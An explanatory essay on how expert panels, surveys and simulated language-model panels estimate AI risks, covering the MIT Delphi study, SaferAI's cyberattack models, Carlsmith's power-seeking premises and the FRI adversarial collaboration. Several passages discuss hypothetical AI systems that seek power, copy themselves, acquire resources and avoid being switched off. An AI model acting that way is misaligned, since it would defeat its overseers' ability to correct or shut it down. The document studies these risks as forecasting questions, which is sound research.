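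The participants also became more confident after the discussion, but those who took a more active part did not have noticeably narrower ranges. Hanea and colleagues therefore suspect that seeing other people's ranges raised confidence more than discussing the evidence did. This fits the Zurich results, and it means an organiser shouldn't treat narrower ranges in the second round as evidence that panel members now know more.

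Neither the reef study nor the tournament had a control group that answered twice without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question. The Zurich experiment did have one, and those students' answers hardly changed between rounds. But they sat in cubicles and weren't allowed to look anything up. Someone with several weeks to reconsider a question about the reef might improve their answer without feedback.

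Discussion probably improves estimates a little when people exchange reasons and then answer in private. The best evidence for this comes from questions that resolved within about a year, often ones on which participants could look up useful data. The evidence is weaker for questions about AI catastrophes because the panel has far fewer facts to share, though discussion can still show an expert that she has misread the question.

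### Agreement or conformity?

When a panel's estimates move closer together, the experts may have learned something, or they may have become uncomfortable about standing out. The Delphi method makes conformity less likely by hiding names, but an expert can still see that her estimate is far from everyone else's, and if she changes it, the final numbers don't show why.

Suppose five experts answer the question about forbidden actions with 5%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60%, and the last expert changes her answer to 25% in the second round. She might explain that she had misread the question and included failed attempts, or that the others probably know more than she does. Deferring to them could be reasonable, but it gives the panel no new information, and an analyst who then treats the five final answers as independent support for a figure near 20% is counting some of the same information twice.

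To tell these cases apart, an organiser has to keep the first answers and ask for written reasons in both rounds. If several people move to the middle without giving a new reason, that suggests conformity. If they all cite a fact that one member brought up, the organiser can check it. If only the junior members changed their answers, the panel may have a problem with status, even if the answers were anonymous.

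Written reasons aren't conclusive, because people often give plausible explanations that had nothing to do with their choice, as the stocking experiment showed. An expert who wants to fit in can quote an argument from the summary. The organiser could test for this by sending half the panel only the reasons and the other half only the numbers. If the experts who see only numbers converge just as much, the arguments probably aren't causing the convergence.

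Hemming and colleagues found little sign of groupthink in the reef study. Participants were reluctant to change their minds, typically revising only three of their 13 best guesses. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggests that stubbornness may be more common than groupthink on AI too. If a panel is still split between 1% and 50% after its members have exchanged reasons, the organiser should publish both rounds of individual estimates next to any combined figure. Otherwise, a reader who sees only the mean of 20% could easily think the experts roughly agree.

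## What have expert panels estimated about AI risks, and can language models stand in for them?

In September 2025, researchers led by Alexander Saeri at MIT began asking 272 experts to put probabilities on 24 kinds of AI risk, from scams to new weapons. They published this Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2026. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. How alarming that is depends on who answered and what they counted as a catastrophe.

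### Who answered, and what they said

The team emailed people it had found through conferences, publications and referrals, and asked them to suggest colleagues. It invited 826 people in these ways, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Everyone needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research. Only nine said they worked at a leading AI company.

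The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than the field as a whole. They also had experts rate only the risks they claimed to know about, so 120 people could rate dangerous capabilities but only 34 could rate environmental harm. This kept people from guessing about risks they didn't know, but someone who chooses to study a risk probably already thinks it is serious.

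For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. They could revise their answers in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The main text gives the panel's final estimates but not how much they changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell what the second and third rounds achieved. The survey also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. The researchers have published their data, so someone else could measure the changes.

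These are the panel's average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks it rated most severe:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
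| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. The true probability could still lie outside them, because a thousand experts who shared the same mistake would produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

The risks also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can do things like deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own aims. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the disaster could count under both of the first two rows. Adding up the rows could therefore count the same disaster twice. The researchers did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe is.

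Judging by the last column, the experts expect fairly ordinary precautions to nearly halve the danger from the first two risks. But the researchers deliberately kept their description of the precautions short, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies, so a government could not use the column to estimate the effect of a particular law.

### What counted as a catastrophe

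The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a catastrophe need not kill anyone. The financial threshold is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. The researchers first set it at $10 billion but raised it after a trial of the survey, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The change left a gap between the "severe" and "catastrophic" levels, so a $50 billion loss fits neither.

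An expert could reach $100 billion in damage by adding up many separate AI-assisted thefts over five years. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so if AI contributes to a growing share of it, this expert could conclude that a catastrophe is likely. Another expert might think only of a single terrible event and give 2%. The top level also includes human extinction, so the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities covers outcomes from large financial losses to extinction, and we can't tell how much of it reflects deaths.

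In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, the estimates for AI by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, according to the MIT researchers' own comparison. The highest of these is about a sixtieth of the 21.5%. Because the two sets of forecasters were answering questions with different thresholds, this gap doesn't show how much they disagree about AI.

One expert on the MIT panel raised another problem, using the example of a formula for estimating kidney function. The formula makes some groups of patients look healthier than they are, so they miss out on transplants and some die. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths or to compare them with the deaths expected under the likely alternative, a blood test that some patients might not be able to afford. The same question arises for every risk on the list, and the choice can change the estimate from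 a large harm to a small one or even a benefit.

The panel's figures are means, so they don't show how sharply the experts disagreed about the likelihood of catastrophic outcomes. The researchers note that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

This caveat is easy to lose when repeating the result. The first headline finding on the project's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", as if the probability were a known property of the risk. The next sentence correctly attributes the figure to the experts' judgement.

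The study is better evidence of which risks worry this panel than of how worried readers should be, and even its ranking is only a rough guide. The top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale, so their order means little. Relying too heavily on AI ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when the researchers asked everyone on the panel to pick three top concerns.

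### Splitting a cyberattack into parts

If an expert says 20% and another says 2%, the two numbers don't reveal what they disagree about. SaferAI, a research organisation, tried to fix this for cyberattacks by asking about the causes separately. Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of attack and calculated the expected yearly harm from each as:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

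Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI increases each of these four factors by 50%, the harm rises to about $101 million, about five times as much, though no single increase is large.

The team first used reports of past attacks to estimate the factors, assuming AI gives attackers no real help. To estimate AI's effect, it used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each based on 40 security problems. Each expert considered one problem at a time, supposed that it was the hardest an AI system could solve, and estimated each factor for attackers who had that system. These estimates link benchmark scores to harm, so when a developer releases a more capable system, an analyst can use its score to estimate the harm without consulting the experts again.

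To make the map, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one of the nine types of attack, in which criminals extort money from small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each, before an online discussion and a second round. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates that completing one such model takes up to a month of part-time work by people with a rare combination of skills.

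The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Their disagreement about the first three also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no obvious limit. It is also hard to know how many more people would take up crime because an AI system can solve a difficult puzzle.

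Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, perhaps because they overlooked the starting value. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, so some experts seem to have been just as confident when they disagreed with the group.

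In seven of the nine models, attackers who used the best AI systems of late 2025 caused more expected harm than attackers without AI. Murray and colleagues nevertheless advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Attackers don't publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks, so even the figures for attacks without AI are uncertain. No data connect benchmark scores to real crime, and the models leave out how defenders might respond. Language models also supplied the estimates for eight of the nine types of attack.

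Murray and colleagues think the results can still help with comparing risks, for example to decide which to tackle first. That is reasonable if the errors are similar across all nine models, because they largely cancel out in a comparison. If the estimates are much too low for one type of attack and about right for another, the ranking may be wrong.

### What happens when estimates are multiplied

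Engineers have split up risks this way for decades. Jackson and colleagues trace the approach to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. An analyst can check some of the parts against data even if the whole accident has never happened. People who disagree about the total can also find which part they disagree about, which is the main benefit Murray and colleagues hope for.

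The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did the same for the loss of control over AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he first circulated in 2021. He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
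| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The forecasting company Good Judgment then had 21 superforecasters review the report and estimate the probabilities themselves. Their typical estimate for all the premises holding together was about 1%.

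A disagreement this large can come from small differences at each step. If someone lowers each of Carlsmith's six figures by a quarter, for example from 40% to 30%, the product falls from 5% to 0.9%. Few people could say confidently whether 30% or 40% is the better estimate for one of these premises. Splitting the estimate into six premises therefore makes the disagreement easier to discuss but doesn't make the total much more certain.

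Multiplying estimates together gives a more accurate result if their errors are unrelated. Suppose each of SaferAI's four factors is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are random in direction, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.3. If all four factors are too high, the product is wrong by a factor of about five. A cautious or alarmed person who estimates all four is likely to make errors in the same direction.

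People may also avoid giving extreme probabilities, which makes their estimates for long chains of steps too low. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, the chance of all six is 53%, but a forecaster who gives each step only 70% gets 12%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that advanced AI will very probably be catastrophic, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith's figures are too low, since someone could just as easily set the probability of every step too high.

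Multiplying probability estimates can give the wrong result if the events have a hidden dependence, even if every estimate is right. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing if the company is careful and a 50% chance if it is careless. An expert who thinks the two cases are equally likely will correctly say that each safeguard has a 30% chance of failing.

- Multiplying the three figures gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.
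- The true chance that all three fail is the average of 0.1% and 12.5%, or 6.3%.

The product is less than half the true figure because the failures are not independent. If the first safeguard fails, the company is probably careless, so the expert should expect the others to fail too.

Carlsmith deals with this by making each premise conditional on the ones before it, but conditional questions are hard to answer. To estimate the fifth premise, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. She might think that people in that world would be frightened into acting, or that they must be bad at controlling AI to have let it happen. If she answers for the present world instead, multiplying the estimates no longer gives the probability that all the premises are true.

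Murray and colleagues similarly ask experts how likely each stage of an attack is to succeed if the previous stage has succeeded. They also account for dependence between a single expert's answers. Suppose one expert gives 10% for each of two steps and another gives 90% for each. Averaging the experts' answers for each step and then multiplying gives 50% × 50% = 25%, but multiplying each expert's own answers first gives 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Their simulation takes all the factors from one expert at a time, so it preserves the differences between more and less worried experts.

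A chain also covers only one route to harm. In SaferAI's models, an attack fails if any included stage fails, although real attackers can sometimes find another way. Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon.

### Simulating the experts

The eight remaining types of attack needed far more estimates than SaferAI could get from busy experts. Murray and colleagues therefore wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity experts and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as each of them. The team ran four tests of this approach, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes:

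- Do the model's estimates reflect how difficult the benchmark problems are? This checks whether it can tell a hard problem from an easy one.
- Does it expect more harm from an AI system that can solve harder problems? This checks the direction of its estimates.
- Do the estimates change sensibly if the attackers are more skilled or the defences stronger? This checks whether it responds to the details of the scenario.
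- Does it agree with human experts?

An estimator whose figures were all double the true values could pass the first three tests. Only the fourth checks the size of the estimates, and it does so by comparing them with other people's opinions.

For the one type of attack that the human panel also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were sometimes 70% lower. Such gaps compound when quantities are multiplied, so if three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37. The human experts also expected AI to increase the harm far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much.

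The human experts could be the ones who are wrong, since a few very high answers pulled their average above the middle half of the results. But the simulated experts also made mistakes that we can identify without knowing the correct estimates. They sometimes expected less harm from a more capable AI system, although their instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts became less certain as they considered more advanced systems, as one would expect, but the simulated experts' uncertainty showed no clear pattern.

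### Testing simulated panels against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz went further in *Scalable Delphi*, giving language models every role in a Delphi study, including the facilitator's. Their panels also had five imaginary experts. Nobody can observe the risks such a panel would estimate, so they tested the panels on related questions with known answers.

Researchers took the published success rates of various AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time and had a panel simulated by a language model estimate it from the rest. The correlation between the estimates and the true rates ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the benchmark and on whether the panel ran on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1.

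A panel that always gave half the true rate would still have a perfect correlation of 1, so the average error is more informative. It was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. This is a good performance, and the models could not have memorised the answers for two of the benchmarks, which came out after the models' training.

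Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether the panels used the evidence. When they hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Most of the improvement came from knowing which AI system was which. The panels had evidently learned a lot about how capable different systems are. That knowledge helps in predicting a test score, but it is only a small part of what is needed to predict how much harm criminals will do.

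The simulated experts' uncertainty ranges were less reliable. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated.

Agreement among experts simulated by one language model mostly reflects the choice of model, so five simulated experts should not be counted as five opinions. In one experiment, different characters played by the same model gave first-round estimates that differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated discussion, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models hardly changed. An organiser would learn more by running the questions on several models and looking at their first answers.

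### Why agreement is not accuracy

Lorenz and Fritz compared language models with human experts by repeating three expert studies. In one, two panels had estimated how much an AI system would help an attacker create harmful software. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5 percentage points on average, but the two panels' estimates differed from each other by 16.6 points. A model can't closely match both panels, and nobody knows which was right.

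The other two studies, one of which was SaferAI's, had similar results. The simulated panels' estimates were close to the human panels' where the experts had a known starting point, but differed more on open-ended quantities and distant dates. For sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under high warming, the simulated panels estimated about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. For 2300, the two language models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Agreement was therefore weakest where there was the least evidence, which is also where people would most want a reliable substitute for experts.

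Agreement between a language model and an expert panel would be weak evidence that either is right, because models learn from text that includes what experts have written, so the two can share a mistake. Suppose everyone who writes about a certain attack assumes that only skilled criminals will attempt it, and puts its chance of success at 30%. A model trained on their writing will probably give about 30% as well. If AI lets unskilled people attempt the attack and the true figure is 10%, both estimates will be too high even though they match.

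Success on benchmarks is stronger evidence, because the answers don't depend on anybody's opinion. But benchmark questions are easier than questions about catastrophe, because a panel estimating a hidden test score can look at many similar scores above and below it. On one of the benchmarks, the panel made its largest error when the hidden system did better than every system the panel had seen. Any estimate of an AI catastrophe has to go much further beyond what anyone has seen.

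Lorenz and Fritz accept that their tests can't prove a panel's estimates of such risks right. They hold that any reliable estimator must be accurate on questions with known answers and sensitive to evidence, so failing either test is a reason to reject a panel. Passing both is a reason to take its estimates seriously on similar questions, such as how a new AI system will do on a security test, but a much weaker reason to believe its estimate of the probability that people will lose control of AI.

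Simulated panels cost little enough to run that researchers can already use them to test a question before people see it, even if the panels' estimates are inaccurate. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's study, their panels gave strangely low figures for the ransom that a victim pays. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the payment is $550,000 when they do. Most of the simulated experts multiplied these figures and started from $165,000, which is the average over all victims, but the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human panel's.

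The disagreement between the two panels revealed the ambiguity. An organiser who checks only the questions where a model and the experts differ will miss any that both misread in the same way, so it is worth reading the reasons behind matching answers too.

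## Why do AI experts give such different answers?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Two people can differ that much because they expect different things to happen, but experts' answers also vary because organisers word their questions differently, ask different sorts of people, or ask people who have read different things. The remedy depends on the cause. An ambiguous question needs rewording rather than more debate, but rewording won't settle whether AI systems will seek power.

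### The wording

The research project AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it asked about the same development in more than one way. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when every occupation could be automated.

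In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a large 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks, but not until 2116 for occupations. These answers seem inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't easily explain the 69-year gap, because the instructions told people to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

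The researchers who were asked about occupations first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of obstacles that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind. The wording affected the forecasts more than a year of news did. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, 13 years earlier.

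AI Impacts also got different answers depending on whether it asked for a year or a probability. In its first survey, it asked some people when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and their median answer was 40 years. It asked others how likely machines were to do every task within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. Anyone comparing two surveys therefore needs to check the form of the question before concluding that experts have changed their minds.

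Estimates of very small risks are especially sensitive to the format of the answer. Someone who thinks a risk is tiny but has to give a percentage may write 1% because it looks like the smallest sensible answer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on members of the public. People who gave a percentage typically put the chance of human extinction this century at a few per cent, while those who filled in the X in "1 in X", with examples of other rare events for comparison, typically put it below one in a million.

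The test shows that many people have no settled belief about a risk like extinction, so the format of the question partly creates the answer. It doesn't show that the second group was right, because a list of rare events encourages people to treat extinction as another rare event, much as percentages encourage them to write 1%. Experts who work with probabilities may be harder to sway, but the difference between one expert's 0.01% and another's 0.1% is hard to interpret unless both have explained how they reached their numbers.

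### The people who answer

An earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. Many people have quoted this as the view of AI experts, but according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 respondents were on a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with broad abilities like a person's. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) adds that the AGI groups expected high-level machine intelligence soonest.

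The conference-goers may have been right, and perhaps chose the subject because they had noticed signs of progress that other researchers missed. But the median of a mixed group depends on how many people of each kind reply, which here depended largely on the mailing lists the organisers chose.

Surveying different people doesn't always change the result. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts had not contacted before. Their views were similar to those of the earlier respondents, which suggests that the first sample was not a fluke. The similarity doesn't show what people who ignored both surveys think.

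Most people ignore survey invitations. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about 10%. When so few people reply, a modest difference between groups in willingness to answer can badly distort the result. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 experts, 300 of whom are worried about AI.

- If 16% of the worried experts and 8% of the others reply, 48 of the 104 replies, or 46%, come from worried experts.
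- If the rates are the other way round, 24 of the 136 replies, or 18%, come from worried experts.

The true share is 30% in both cases, and nothing in the replies would tell the organiser which way they were off.

Survey organisers can correct for some differences between those who reply and those who don't. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed their eight-hour survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. This made little difference to most of the results. But weighting by age or continent doesn't help if, among economists of the same age on the same continent, those most excited about AI were the most likely to complete the survey.

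Selection is a harder problem in surveys of AI safety researchers, because people who fear AI are more likely to enter the field in the first place. If its members typically put the risk at 20%, that figure may partly reflect what they believed when they joined rather than what they learned from their research. A survey organiser could look into this by asking newcomers for an estimate and asking again after a few years, although those who became less worried might have left by then.

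Selection also affects who is sceptical. People who think AI could kill everyone may refuse to work on making it more capable, which leaves those jobs to people who are less worried. Those who take the jobs may also find it uncomfortable to believe that their work is dangerous, and some own shares in their employers. People who find the risk far-fetched seldom spend years studying it, so they may be confident partly because they haven't read much about it. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that closed within months, where expecting little change is often right. That habit could mislead them if AI develops in sudden jumps.

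So a reader who discounts the worried experts because of how they came to the field should also discount the sceptics. Selection then gives no reason to prefer either side's estimates. It is mainly a reason to distrust any average that depends on how many of each group the organiser recruited.

### What they know

Field wanted to find out whether sceptical experts had simply not come across the arguments. The respondents, most of them academics, rated how well they knew various ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements. One idea was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (Field's abstract says that 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

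People who knew the safety literature tended to be more worried. One idea in that literature is scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI system that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests from results like these that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People may also have read about safety because they were already worried. The sample included roughly ten safety researchers, most of whom came through a single fellowship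 programme. They both knew the terms and worried about the risk, so they would have produced some correlation by themselves.

A sceptic could also reverse the argument and say that worry comes from not understanding how the systems work, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about standard machine-learning concepts. Neither side can settle the disagreement by pointing to gaps in the other's knowledge.

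Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better way to test whether knowledge changes minds. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to show that the reading had caused it. Only 87 people reached this part, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a poor test of whether years of reading would change people's views.

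### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to examine their disagreements. Few participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had changed their minds about AI, and critics suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

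The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The organisers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 worried participants whom they expected to put it above 10%, mainly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

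| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
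| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides hardly moved towards each other on the main question, and little of the change came from argument. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well either. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's list of the other's arguments closely resembled the list the other group gave for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that someone can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But the similarity between the lists is evidence against the idea that the sceptics had never heard the case for worrying, or that the worried participants had only talked to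 each other.

People also often finish an adversarial collaboration without clearly changing their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way. Those scholars often had new experiments to argue over, unlike the participants in this project.

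Wording explains part of the gap. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which AI takes control but leaves people alive would not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* objected to the focus on extinction, which the reader thought perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The sceptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. But the two medians were still 1% and 32% when the question was about the deaths of 60% of humanity.

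Most of what remains looks like real disagreement. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and society to respond to warning signs. The worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Koçak and colleagues sort disagreements about AI into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, and these would mostly count as causal. But the two sides also disagreed about how to reason. The worried participants would rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Wording the question more carefully probably wouldn't settle that dispute.

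The size of the gap is weak evidence of how far apart experts usually are, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. Participants may also have been slower to change their minds because they knew they had been invited to represent one side. The sceptics' final estimates also varied widely, from 0.0001% to 2%, a 20,000-fold range, compared with 2.4% to 55% among the worried participants.

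### What a crux is worth

The participants' main job was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger question, usually ones that would be settled by 2030. A crux's value depends on how much each answer would change someone's mind and how likely that answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a woman who thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI systems will try to copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030.

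- If they do, she will raise her estimate to 28%, a move of 8 points.
- If they don't, she will lower it to 15.7%, a move of 4.3 points.
- On average, she expects to move by 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 points.

Now suppose that a shocking event would raise her estimate to 60%, but she gives it only a 1% chance of happening. She would barely be reassured if it didn't happen, so on average she expects her estimate to move by only about 0.8 percentage points. The event would be a good warning sign, but she expects to learn less from waiting to see whether it happens.

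Counting percentage points undervalues changes in small risks, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the risk but is only a tenth of a point. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore use a logarithmic measure, which gives the expected fall in a person's uncertainty. The uncertainty in a probability p is:

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With logarithms to base 10, the woman's uncertainty is now 0.2173. After she learns the answer to the crux, it will be 0.2575 if the answer is yes and 0.1888 if it is no, which averages 0.2128 at her odds. The crux therefore reduces her uncertainty by 0.0045 on average. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.2173, so the crux provides about 2% of the possible reduction, which makes it a good question by the project's standards.

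Very confident people can't expect any crux to change their forecasts much. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't, without contradicting herself, think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later be above 1%, because then it should already be above 0.1%.

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, each side's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, and the worried participants' was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates. Neither question specifies what would have persuaded these people, so neither helps anyone decide what to look for in the world.

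A more informative crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The worried participants thought it much more likely, and would be somewhat reassured if years passed without it. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

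So answering even one of the best questions would leave nearly all of the disagreement unresolved. Some popular topics were even less useful. Learning whether the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them, would not change the view of the median person on either side.

These values are rough. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions, and with 22 people, chance could explain much of the ranking. The organisers also asked about one crux at a time, but a sceptic who would dismiss any single surprise might reconsider after three in the same year. No one has shown that these are the best questions available, either. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 more questions, which they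 valued in a similar way.

### Progress or consequences?

Two experts who disagree about AI's effects may expect it to improve at different speeds, or they may agree about the speed but disagree about what highly capable AI would do. Karger and colleagues separated these two kinds of disagreement by asking for forecasts of the US economy under three scenarios, ranging from slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, to rapid progress, in which it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents said how likely each scenario was, then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and under each scenario.

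Such answers separate a disagreement into parts. In an invented example, Anna and Ben both expect growth of 2% a year unless AI progress is rapid.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 15% | 3% | 2.15% |
| Ben | 20% | 7% | 3.00% |
| Anna, with Ben's chance of rapid progress | 20% | 3% | 2.20% |
| Anna, with Ben's growth figure | 15% | 7% | 2.75% |

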